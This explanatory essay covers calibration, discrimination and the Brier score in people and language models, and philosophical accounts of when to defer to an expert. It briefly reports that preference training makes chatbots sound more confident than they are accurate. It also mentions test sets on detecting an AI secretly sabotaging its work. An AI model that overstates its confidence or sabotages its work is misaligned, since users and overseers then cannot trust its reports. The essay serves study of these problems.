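# When should a miscalibrated human defer to a miscalibrated AI?

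## Confidence, calibration and the ways to share a decision

A person who asks an AI system a question often already has their own answer. If the two answers differ, the person must choose one or combine them. Confidence is a poor guide to that decision when neither the person's nor the AI's matches how often they are right. People and large language models (the systems behind chatbots) both tend to be overconfident, as Steyvers and Peters (2025) note in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*. The problem is then to determine when the person should adopt the AI's answer, keep their own, or combine the two.

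Suppose a tenant wants to know whether her lease lets her leave on one month's notice. She has read it and is 95% confident that it does. She gives the lease to a chatbot, which answers with 99% confidence that it does not. The chatbot's confidence is higher, but a confidence level means little until we know how often answers given at that level have turned out right. The tenant may also know something that is not in the lease, such as what the landlord agreed to by email.

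Interest in such numbers began with weather forecasting. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, proposed attaching a single number to every forecast. Psychologists later ran experiments on people's stated probabilities, which *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed. Machine-learning researchers now apply much the same measures to AI models. The vocabulary comes from several fields, and different authors use different words for the same thing.

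### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often one is right. Of the answers that a well-calibrated person gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that a single wrong answer given with 70% confidence does not show that someone is miscalibrated, but giving 70% to 10,000 independent propositions of which only 25 are true does.

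Researchers measure calibration by grouping past answers by stated confidence and plotting the share that was right in each group against that confidence. In the simplest format, a person picks an answer (is absinthe a precious stone or a liqueur?) and then states the probability that it is correct. With two options, this confidence cannot sensibly fall below 50%, since anyone who thought their answer was probably wrong would switch to the other. The tenant's 95% is likewise her stated probability that her own answer is right, unlike a rain forecaster's 30%, which is the probability of rain.

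Overconfidence means that average stated confidence is higher than the share of answers that are right. Because this compares averages, errors in opposite directions can cancel. Someone who gives equal numbers of "90%" and "60%" answers, and is right on 80% of the first and 70% of the second, has a mean confidence and an accuracy of 75%, even though their confidence is 10 points too high at one level and 10 points too low at the other. Computer scientists therefore often report the expected calibration error, which is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across the confidence levels.

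Calibration also depends on how cases are grouped. A doctor whose confidence matches her record over all patients may still be overconfident about children and underconfident about adults. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines calibration relative to a particular grouping of cases. To be calibrated, a predictor needs to know only the overall frequency if all cases form one group, but nearly everything there is to know about each case if the grouping is very fine.

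That weakest form of calibration is easy to achieve and not very useful. A forecaster who answers 100 yes/no questions, gets 75 right and attaches 75% to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from the confidence which 25 answers to check. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, described two well-calibrated extremes: a perfect forecaster, who gives only 0% or 100% and is never wrong, and a "useless" one, who repeats the probability the listener already held.

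A second forecaster also gets 75 of the 100 right, but says "99%" whenever the answer is right and "90%" whenever it is wrong. The mean stated confidence is 96.75%, almost 22 points too high. Yet a listener who knows this habit can switch to the opposite answer whenever the forecaster says "90%" and be right on all 100 questions. The second forecaster has discrimination, which the first lacks. Discrimination means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its general level. Psychologists call it metacognitive sensitivity, and some of the forecasting literature calls it resolution.

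The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer got higher confidence than every wrong one, so the first forecaster scores 0.5 and the second 1. Only the order of the confidences matters, so a model that lowered every confidence by ten points would have the same AUROC. The confidence that models report in words is often on the wrong scale, so *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on the AUROC rather than on calibration measures.

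A model that separates positive from negative cases perfectly can be underconfident as well as overconfident. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) gives the example of a model that scores every positive case slightly above one half and every negative case slightly below. Real systems are less extreme, but their calibration and discrimination can also differ. *System Switch* (2026) tested fast decision models on 600 questions and found that calibration did not predict discrimination. Among the models not trained on the task, the two best calibrated ranked only in the middle by AUROC.

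Poor calibration and poor discrimination need different repairs. Recalibration replaces a stated confidence with the accuracy of past answers given at that confidence. If "90%" answers have been right 60% of the time, the next "90%" becomes 60%. This cannot separate right answers from wrong ones with the same stated confidence, because it adjusts them all equally. Li and Steyvers (2025) observe in *Beyond Accuracy* that such after-the-fact corrections can often fix a model's calibration, while better discrimination usually requires changing the model's design or training.

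Recalibration also has limits. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that the past cases must match the new ones in difficulty, and that a human judge who suspects that someone is adjusting their figures may start to shade them in response. They also objected on theoretical grounds that when a judge's probabilities are badly calibrated but obey the laws of probability, correcting them may break those laws. For example, the adjusted figures for a full set of mutually exclusive outcomes may not add up to 100%.

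High accuracy doesn't guarantee good discrimination either. Li and Steyvers modeled a person with well-calibrated confidence who chooses between their own answer and an AI's. In some conditions, the less accurate of two AIs left the person more accurate, because its confidence was a better guide to when to ignore it. The effect vanished for a person who was only guessing, because such a person should always take the AI's answer, so only the AI's accuracy matters.

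### The Brier score

The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence in each answer and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and stating 50% confidence every time gives 0.25. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced the score for rain forecasts. Brier (1950) explained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that forecasters under other scoring systems could do better by "playing the system" than by reporting what they thought. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to report anything else.

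A line of algebra shows why it works. Suppose that answers of a certain kind are right with probability *a*, and someone states confidence *q*. The expected score is

*a*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *a*)*q*² = (*q* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*).

Only the first term depends on what the person states, and it is smallest when *q* equals *a*. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

The same line splits the score into two parts. Let *q* be one of the confidence levels that a person uses and *a* the share of answers at that level that were right. The first term, averaged over all levels, is the calibration part, which penalizes confidence levels that differ from the share of right answers. Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that this part equals the improvement in score that recalibration would have brought on those same answers. Statisticians call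 the averaged second term refinement. It is the best score anyone could get by keeping the forecaster's grouping of cases and changing only the confidence level given to each group, as Foster and Hart (2026) explain in *Proper Calibeating*.

Refinement splits once more. If *p* is the overall accuracy, it equals *p*(1 − *p*) minus a discrimination part, which measures how widely the accuracies at the different confidence levels spread around *p*. In full:

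Brier score = *p*(1 − *p*) + calibration part − discrimination part.

Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest calling the first term "knowledge" when the person chooses an answer and then rates their confidence in it, because the term then reflects how often the person picks the right option. Above 50% accuracy, the term shrinks as accuracy rises.

Brier's own data include an early example of good discrimination with poor calibration. In a series of 85 forecasts, it rained after 7% of those that put the chance of rain below 20%, and after 50% of those that put it at 80% or more. The forecaster could clearly tell wetter days from drier ones, but the stated probabilities needed adjusting, as Brier remarked.

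Foster and Hart argue in *Calibeating* that one should look for expertise with the Brier score and not with its calibration part alone, because a forecaster can always drive that part toward zero, whatever happens. But the total score can mislead too, and a listener who has the track records learns more from its calibration and refinement parts separately. For example, two forecasters might each be right 75% of the time. The first says "75%" every time and scores 0.1875, all of it refinement. The second says "99%" when right and "90%" when wrong, and scores 0.2026, which is slightly worse, but all of it is calibration penalty. Recalibration would reduce the second score to zero and leave the first unchanged.

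### Ways to share a decision

To defer is to use another party's answer instead of one's own. The tenant defers if she sets her own answer aside for the chatbot's and gives her landlord two months' notice. She can decide whether to defer question by question, or adopt a standing policy. Whether she can defer at all depends on how the work is arranged, and Nalisnick and colleagues distinguish three basic arrangements.

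In *assistance* the human sees the AI's output and then makes the final decision, as when a radiologist consults image-analysis software or someone asks a chatbot for advice. The result depends on both the quality of the advice and how the human reacts to it.

*Combination* merges two separately made judgements by a formula. Astronomers have identified supernovae by combining volunteers' classifications with a neural network's. In the tenant's case, the average of her 95% for "yes" and the chatbot's 1% would be 48%, a narrow "no".

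*Delegation* assigns each case to one party, who alone decides it. For example, on many online platforms a model removes obviously prohibited content and passes ambiguous posts to human moderators. A router is the rule or model that determines, case by case, whether to use the human's answer or the AI's. Machine-learning researchers call the training of routers "learning to defer", where "defer" usually means that the machine hands a case to a human.

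There are two standards for judging whether sharing a decision helps. Complementarity, which some papers call synergy, means the team does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Augmentation means the team does better than the human alone, whether or not it beats the AI alone. If a person is right on 80% of cases, an AI on 85% and the two together on 83%, there is augmentation without complementarity. The standards differ only when the AI is better than the human, because otherwise a team that beats the human also beats the AI. Augmentation may be enough for a hospital that must by law leave the diagnosis to a doctor. In the example above, though, a hospital that is free to let the AI decide alone would lose two percentage points of accuracy by using the team instead.

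### A running example

The figures below are invented to illustrate the later arguments. A human and an AI separately answer the same 1,000 yes/no cases, each using only two levels of confidence.

The human's record:

| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 320 | 80 | 80% |
| 70% | 600 | 390 | 210 | 65% |
| All | 1,000 | 710 | 290 | 71% |

The AI's record:

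| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 90% | 500 | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 750 | 250 | 75% |

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The AI gave its higher confidence level to 60% of its 750 right answers and 20% of its 250 wrong ones. The right answer therefore has higher confidence with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the two tie with probability 0.44, so the AI's AUROC is 0.48 + 0.44/2 = 0.70. The same calculation gives 0.59 for the human.

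| Measure | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 75% |
| Mean stated confidence | 80% | 94.5% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 19.5 points |
| AUROC | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Brier score | 0.2110 | 0.2141 |
| Knowledge term, *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.2059 | 0.1875 |
| Calibration part | 0.0105 | 0.0491 |
| Discrimination part | 0.0054 | 0.0225 |
| Brier score after recalibration | 0.2005 | 0.1650 |

The AI is more than twice as overconfident as the human, but it is also more accurate, and its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. Most of its excess confidence comes from its "90%" answers, where its confidence is 30 points too high. The human is most overconfident at the highest confidence level, by 15 points. The human's raw Brier score is slightly better than the AI's, but only because the human is better calibrated. After both are recalibrated on these records, the AI's score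 is clearly better.

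## How people and AI models misjudge their own accuracy

Recalibration corrects only consistent errors. Someone who is always ten percentage points overconfident is easy to correct, but someone who is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones needs a different correction for each. People and language models both show the second pattern. They differ more in how their confidence responds to feedback and to the wording of a question.

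### Three kinds of human overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three errors that psychologists have called "overconfidence". Overestimation is believing one performed better than one did, as when a student who got three quiz questions right believes she got five. Overplacement is exaggerating how well one did compared with others. Overprecision is being too certain that a belief is accurate. Researchers usually test for overprecision by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains some quantity, such as the length of the Nile. In the studies the paper reviews, fewer than half of these ranges contained the right figure.

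When people state their confidence in a single answer, overestimation and overprecision can't be told apart, because being too sure of the answer is the same as overestimating one's chance of being right. Most studies of AI models also measure this kind of overconfidence. To separate the two errors, Moore and Healy asked 82 participants about their scores on whole quizzes. Each participant took 18 ten-question quizzes, with an easy, a medium and a hard one on each of six topics. Before and after each quiz, participants gave a probability for every possible score, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. Their pay depended partly on a proper scoring rule of the same type as Brier's. The table shows average scores and the estimates participants made after a quiz but before seeing the answers. Overplacement is participants' believed lead over the other person minus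 their actual lead.

| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

Moore and Healy found that on hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but underestimated how well they had done compared with others. On easy quizzes, both errors reversed. Someone can therefore be too sure of their answer to a hard question and still believe that others would do better, so overconfidence alone doesn't make a person unwilling to defer. But participants compared themselves only with other people, and people may rate themselves differently against an AI.

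Overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. Moore and Healy used each set of stated probabilities to find the range of scores that came closest to 90% confidence. Participants gave these ranges an average probability of 90.5%, but the ranges contained the actual score only 73.1% of the time. This hit rate was 55.1% before the quiz, when participants knew little about it, and 85.6% just after it.

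### Why hard questions produce overconfidence

The hard-easy effect is the tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Moore and Healy explain it without any wish to flatter oneself. After a quiz, people have only a rough impression of how they did, so they combine it with what they expected beforehand:

estimated score = *w* × expected score + (1 − *w*) × impression,

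where the weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the impression is less reliable. Suppose that someone expected 5 out of 10 and that *w* is 0.2. If the true score is 1 and the impression is right on average, the estimate is 1.8, which is too high. If the true score is 9, the estimate is 8.2, which is too low. People know even less about how others did, so they keep those estimates closer to 5. With a weight of 0.5, the person who scored 1 would guess that others scored 3, and the person who scored 9 would guess 7. This produces the pattern of overplacement in the table. The theory does not explain overprecision, as Moore and Healy acknowledge.

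A perfectly rational judge would also show the hard-easy effect if they could not see how hard each case was, according to *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*. Suppose a doctor sees equal numbers of easy and hard cases and cannot tell them apart. She gets 90% of the easy ones right and 60% of the hard ones. Her best policy is to report 75% confidence every time. She is then calibrated over all her cases, but 15 points overconfident on the hard ones and 15 points underconfident on the easy ones. Recalibrating her on her whole record would change nothing, but someone who could sort the cases by difficulty could correct both errors.

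*The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure* tested nurses in a realistic clinical simulation. The nurses were overconfident in hard judgements and underconfident in easy ones. Their confidence was also worse at separating right judgements from wrong ones when the task was hard.

### Whether the questions are to blame

The best-known experiments used general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, like the one about absinthe. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* recounts a study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) in which people who said they were 100% sure were right only 70 to 85% of the time. Psychologists put such results down to flaws in thinking, such as recalling mainly the evidence that supports one's answer.

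Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) offered a different explanation in *Probabilistic Mental Models*. People often answer by inference from a cue that usually works. Asked whether Rome or New York is farther south, many would reason from the climate and wrongly say Rome. Quiz writers like such questions. If a test has more of them than everyday life does, people's confidence may match their accuracy in everyday life but be too high for the test. Researchers can avoid this by drawing questions at random from a natural set, such as all large German cities.

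*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) reviewed 95 data sets in which researchers selected the questions and 35 in which they drew the questions at random. Mean confidence was 73% in both groups. Accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so people were overconfident by 9 points and 1 point respectively.

Griffin and Tversky had objected in 1992 that random questions might be easier, and that the hard-easy effect could then explain the difference. Juslin and colleagues therefore compared hard sets of selected and random questions on which accuracy was the same, about 65%. Overconfidence was 10 points on the selected questions and 5 on the random ones. So how the questions were chosen affected overconfidence even when difficulty was equal, but people were still somewhat overconfident on hard questions chosen at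 random.

Juslin and colleagues also argued that much of the hard-easy effect comes from statistical artefacts. One arises because the confidence scale has limits. With two options, confidence runs from 50% to 100%, so a reporting error can only lower a figure of 100% and only raise one of 50%. This pulls confidence down on easy questions and up on hard ones. Another arises because researchers calculate overconfidence by subtracting accuracy from confidence, so chance variation in accuracy changes the result. Suppose a person's true accuracy and confidence are both 75%. If luck raises their accuracy to 80% on one set of questions, they look 5 points underconfident, and if it lowers their accuracy to 70% on another, they look 5 points overconfident. In the random question sets from their own laboratory, overconfidence rose by 6.3 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy. After they corrected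 for both artefacts, the rise was 2 points, which was not reliably different from zero.

Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996) argued in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* that biased selection of questions could not explain overconfidence and that drawing questions at random did not eliminate it. Juslin and colleagues replied that the studies cited as proof had used hard topics. They found no study with randomly drawn questions in which people answered more than 75% of the questions correctly and were still significantly overconfident.

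For someone deciding whether to defer, the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy in the cases at hand matters more than its cause. People probably seek advice most often on questions they find hard, which are not a random sample of the questions they face, so their overconfidence on those questions can be large even if their thinking has no general flaw. But the dispute over the cause is a reason not to apply a correction measured on trivia questions to someone's everyday work.

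### Getting a confidence from a language model

A person's confidence is usually whatever they report. Researchers can obtain a language model's confidence in several ways, and the results may disagree.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage or a phrase such as "somewhat high". This works with any chatbot, but the figures are coarse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models. On one of its tests, the models that answer without extended reasoning gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases, much as people do. "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did so in 61% of cases.

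A second method uses the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens (words or parts of words). If the options are labelled A to D, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in option B. In a variant, researchers show the model an answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "true". Commercial providers often don't disclose these probabilities. They are also less informative when the model reasons before answering. Michael and colleagues point out that once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" is almost certain to follow, however weak the reasoning was.

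A third method is to ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, with 20 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. For multiple-choice questions, the confidence was the share of answers that matched the most common one. For open questions, they grouped answers with the same meaning and measured how widely the answers spread over the groups. Repeated sampling takes more compute, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain. In this study, asking the model for its confidence and then recalibrating the figures gave a better Brier score.

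Finally, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input and predicts whether the model's answer is right. Users of commercial chatbots can't do this because they don't have access to that activity. Xu and colleagues suggest using probes to catch models that are confidently wrong, but did not test any.

### How training can spoil calibration

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text. The usual training objective is a proper score, like the Brier score, so the model does best by giving each token its true probability. Models at this stage, called base models, are generally well calibrated. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and to produce answers that people prefer.

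*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the effect of this later training on six open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. It compared the base and fully trained versions of each model on exam-style questions with four options, using the token probabilities as confidence. Average accuracy was 68% for the base models and 73% for the fully trained versions in the normal chat format. But the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 6 points to 22. About 13 of the 16 added points came from the training itself and the rest from the chat format. The error rose by 5 points for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and by 36 points for the small Gemma 3 4B.

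Training on human preferences is a likely cause. In its common form, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Leng and colleagues that these rating models often rate confident answers higher, whether or not the answers are right. A chatbot trained on such ratings would learn to sound sure. But the six-model comparison covers all the later training together, so it cannot separate the harm caused by preference training from the harm caused by learning to follow instructions.

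### Measurements on recent models

Averaged over many tasks, recent models are about as overconfident as people are on selected trivia questions. Michael and colleagues tested models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on trivia, reading, logic and other questions. The models' mean confidence was 88% and their mean accuracy was 79%, a gap of 9 points. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 59%. On the easier science trivia and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

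Later models differ widely. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished four-option questions. These were split equally among spatial reasoning, exact calculation, identifying a particular word in a well-known book, and "unknowable" questions, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would earn a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than this random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is worse than if it had stated 50% every time.

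Larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better than older ones. Flash-Lite, one of the newest, did worse than Google's previous generation. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so a user who lowers every AI's stated confidence by a standard amount would make some models' figures worse. Developers have since released stronger models, which need to be measured separately.

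Discrimination also varies between language models, and Li and Steyvers found large differences that accuracy did not fully explain. It can also disappear on a particular kind of task. Xu and colleagues included three sets of questions about detecting deception, such as whether an AI was secretly sabotaging its work. GPT-5-mini answered 58 to 82% of the questions correctly, depending on the set, but every confidence measure they tried had an AUROC of about 0.50, so the model's confidence did not indicate which answers were wrong.

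### People and models on the same questions

Few studies have measured the confidence of people and current models on the same questions. In *ConfidenceBench*, one volunteer answered all 200 questions with internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly and had a Brier score of 0.105, close to the scores of the two best models.

The volunteer and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached similar scores in different ways. Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so its knowledge term, *p*(1 − *p*), was 0.143, against 0.208 for the volunteer. Discrimination, less the penalty for poor calibration, lowered that term by 0.103 for the volunteer and 0.040 for Gemini. The volunteer therefore knew fewer answers but made up for it with more informative confidence. However, this is only one person, and a quarter of the test's questions were obvious guesses, which made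 it easier to tell likely errors from safe answers.

Xu and colleagues used a much larger human sample, recruiting more than 420 people online to answer the same questions as GPT-5-mini. They wanted to test whether confidence could be used to route cases between people and the model. Individual people were right 43.5% of the time and the model 68.9%, excluding one set of questions that the model almost always got right. The gap depended heavily on the subject. The model beat the majority vote of the human participants by 32 points on a set of varied reasoning puzzles, but trailed it by about 2 points on one of the deception sets. The participants were not experts, and specialists might have done much better on the graduate-level science questions.

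### Difficulty, subject, feedback and phrasing

*Difficulty* affects people and models in a similar way. To vary it precisely, Michael and colleagues gave models a person's sex and current age, then asked them to guess the person's age at death and estimate how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. For the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34%, while the actual probability was 10%. For the 20-year margin, their confidence was 80% and the actual probability was 92%. Like the people in the quiz experiment, the models were more confident when the task was easier, but the difference was too small.

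Reasoning models did much better on this test. When the best achievable probability fell by 10 points, their overconfidence rose by an average of 1.7 points, compared with 7.3 points for the other models. The reasoning models' mean confidence of 53.5% was also very close to their mean accuracy of 54.2%. The life tables are public, so the models may have seen them in training, and the reasoning models' advantage may be smaller on other tasks.

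The subject of a question affects overconfidence even when difficulty is equal. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* gave the same people ten general-knowledge questions and three short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. On average, they got 6.64 of the questions and 1.86 of the puzzles right, and the two proportions did not differ significantly. But they underestimated their general-knowledge score, at 5.92, and overestimated their puzzle score, at 2.41. Most of the evidence on models separates subject from difficulty less cleanly, because the subjects on which models are overconfident also tend to be harder for them.

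Feedback sometimes improves people's calibration, within limits. Weather forecasters, who soon find out whether it rained, are well calibrated, unlike most of the other groups that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Moore and Healy's participants learned their actual scores after every quiz, but their estimates were no better at the end of the 18 rounds.

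A language model in ordinary use doesn't learn from how its answers turned out unless its developer retrains it. This makes its errors more stable than a person's, so a correction based on its record can keep working as long as the same version is in use. The record may not apply to the next version, as the Flash-Lite case suggests.

The way a question is phrased changes how accurate people and AI models say they are. When Gigerenzer asked people after 50 questions how many they had got right, their overconfidence disappeared. Kahneman and Tversky replied that such estimates are generally too low, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. The same person can therefore appear overconfident about single answers and underconfident about the whole set.

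Irrelevant cues can change a model's confidence. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested three older models by telling them to answer as an expert, a layperson, or someone of a given race, gender or age. The models' confidence shifted in line with stereotypes, while their accuracy stayed the same.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer is presented as the model's own or the user's. For identical answers, confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average when the answer was presented as the model's own, depending on how they measured confidence. Presenting an answer as the user's also brought confidence closer to accuracy. The models had to rate all four options, including the three wrong ones, so the effect may be smaller for answers that a model has chosen itself. Even so, a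 model's track record is a safe basis for recalibration only if the new confidence ratings are obtained with the same method and wording as the old ones.

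## What it means to defer to a fallible expert

A person can use a good record of an AI's past answers to learn how reliable its stated confidence is. They still have to decide whether to adopt only the AI's answer or its confidence as well. Philosophers who study knowledge and belief have precisely defined both kinds of deference, mostly with human experts in mind.

Suppose a patient has one of two diseases, A or B. A doctor thinks it is B, but an AI says it is A with 99% confidence. In similar cases, the AI has been right 90% of the time when it reported 99% confidence. If nothing else bears on the case, the doctor should accept the AI's diagnosis but treat it as 90% likely to be correct. This difference matters if the treatment for A is dangerous and worth giving only when A is more than 95% probable. She should then withhold the treatment, although she would give it if she took the AI's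 confidence at face value.

### Expert principles

The simplest account of deference covers confidence. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, adapts it from the logician Haim Gaifman. A person treats an advisor as an expert on a subject if, for every claim *H* about that subject and every probability *x*,

P(*H*, given that the advisor's probability for *H* is *x*) = *x*.

Someone who treats a weather forecaster this way and learns that she puts the chance of rain at 60% will put it at 60% too. Elga points out that this means deferring both to her information and to her judgement, which is how she forms opinions from that information. Her judgement can be poor even when her information is good, since she may have all the data but misread it because she is drunk. She may also read her data perfectly but lack information that her listener has, for example that the listener has been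 secretly seeding the clouds.

In the cloud-seeding case, the listener should adopt the probability that the forecaster would have if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls this treating her as a "guru". If *P*′ stands for the advisor's probabilities and *X* for the listener's extra information, the rule is

P(*H*, given that the advisor has *P*′) = *P*′(*H*, given *X*).

The tenant from the earlier example is in this position if her landlord agreed to something by email and the chatbot has seen only the lease. She can also show the chatbot the email and get a new answer at once, which is often impossible with a human expert.

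The doctor's AI fails the expert principle because its judgement is flawed. When it states 99%, the doctor should be only 90% confident. After recalibration, the corrected figure satisfies the principle for cases like those in the record. Elga thinks complete deference is reasonable only in idealized circumstances. For example, if a trusted forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants, her listeners should conclude that something had gone wrong with her.

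### Letting the expert decide

Expert principles also have a problem when experts doubt themselves. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls an expert "modest" if she is not certain that her opinions are the ones to defer to. A listener who supposes that they are cannot copy all her opinions, because the listener is then certain of something she doubts. The usual repair is to adopt the opinions she would have after learning that hers are the expert ones. The paper shows that this is too weak, using an example with two possibilities in which the expert gives 80% to whichever is false. A person who is undecided between the two can satisfy the repaired principle, yet would lose every even-money bet if this expert chose which side to take.

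Their own proposal starts from decisions. To defer to an expert is to prefer, for any decision, that it rest on the expert's probabilities and not on one's own, as if giving the expert power of attorney. They proved that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. For any quantity *X* and any threshold *t*,

one's estimate of *X*, given that the expert's estimate is at least *t*, is also at least *t*.

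For a yes/no claim, the estimate is a probability. Given that the expert is at least 80% sure, the listener should be at least 80% sure too. Testing yes/no claims alone is not enough, because a decision's payoff may depend on several possible outcomes. Dorst and colleagues constructed a case with three outcomes in which a person trusts the expert on every yes/no claim but expects to lose on a bet that the expert is certain to recommend.

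The doctor's AI fails Total Trust at the 99% threshold, because she should be only 90% sure that a patient has disease A when the AI gives a probability of at least 99%. Suppose that treating a patient who has the disease brings a benefit of 1 unit, and treating one who does not have it does 19 units of harm. Treatment breaks even at 95%, since 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19 = 0. It has an expected gain of 0.8 units at the AI's stated 99%, but an expected loss of 1 unit at the actual 90%. If the doctor acts on the AI's probabilities, she would therefore do better to treat none of the patients at that confidence than to treat them all.

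The same AI can still decide which of two diseases to investigate first, if that depends only on which is more likely. The threshold for that decision is 50%, and the AI's answers are right 90% of the time. Its overconfidence in stating 99% for those answers matters only for decisions with a threshold between 90% and 99%.

Total Trust even permits some overconfidence. The blog post *Local Trust*, which builds on the work of Dorst and colleagues, describes a forecaster, Alice, who only states 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%. When she states 75%, the chance of rain is 70%. Suppose it rains after 35 of her 50 forecasts of "75%" and after all 10 of her forecasts of "100%". Rain then follows 45 of her 60 forecasts at or above 75%, which is exactly 75%, so she passes at that threshold. Someone who relied on her figures would make slightly bad bets at "75%", but the good bets at "100%" would make up for them.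 A listener does better by using her figures than by ignoring them, and better still by reading her "75%" as 70%.

Dorst and colleagues proved that a person totally trusts an expert about a quantity exactly when the person expects the expert's estimate to be more accurate than their own on every proper scoring measure. A better score on only one of these measures, such as the Brier score, is not enough. If the doctor would otherwise give each disease 50%, her expected Brier score is 0.25, while the AI's 99% answers score about 0.10. The AI is far more accurate by this measure, but she still should not let it decide on the dangerous treatment.

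Most experts deserve deference only on some subjects. For this limited deference, Dorst and colleagues proved that anyone who doesn't satisfy Total Trust in an expert on a question should not let the expert make every decision that depends on it. They conjectured, but did not prove, that satisfying Total Trust is always enough to justify letting the expert make those decisions. The treatment example needs only the proved result.

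### Who would be right if we disagreed?

Total Trust concerns an expert whose probabilities you would use in place of your own. Elga's rule for disagreement applies more widely, to advisors who are better than you, worse or just as good. Under this rule, when an advisor disagrees with you, your probability that you are right should equal your *prior* estimate of being right in such a disagreement. That estimate should be made without your reasoning about the disputed question, but it should take account of the circumstances, such as how confident each of you was, or whether the advisor was working in heat that made it hard for her to think.

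Elga defends the rule with a story about two friends who judge a long series of horse races. They start out thinking they are equally good judges, and nobody tells them the results. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed. After many disagreements, this friend could conclude that the other had made most of the mistakes and was therefore the worse judge. That conclusion would be absurd, since they have only compared verdicts.

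Some philosophers reply that the party who assessed the evidence correctly may keep their view. Even if this is right as an account of rationality, it doesn't help a person decide whether to defer, because they don't know which party assessed the evidence correctly.

A restaurant bill is a harder case for the rule. One friend works out that each person owes $28, and the other gets $280. Elga thinks the first friend may dismiss $280 as absurd, but only because finding an answer absurd is one of the circumstances of the dispute. Before doing the sum, the first friend would have expected to be right in a dispute where the other's answer looked absurd. If the other friend finds $28 just as absurd, and past disputes of that kind have gone each way equally often, the first friend should be only 50% confident.

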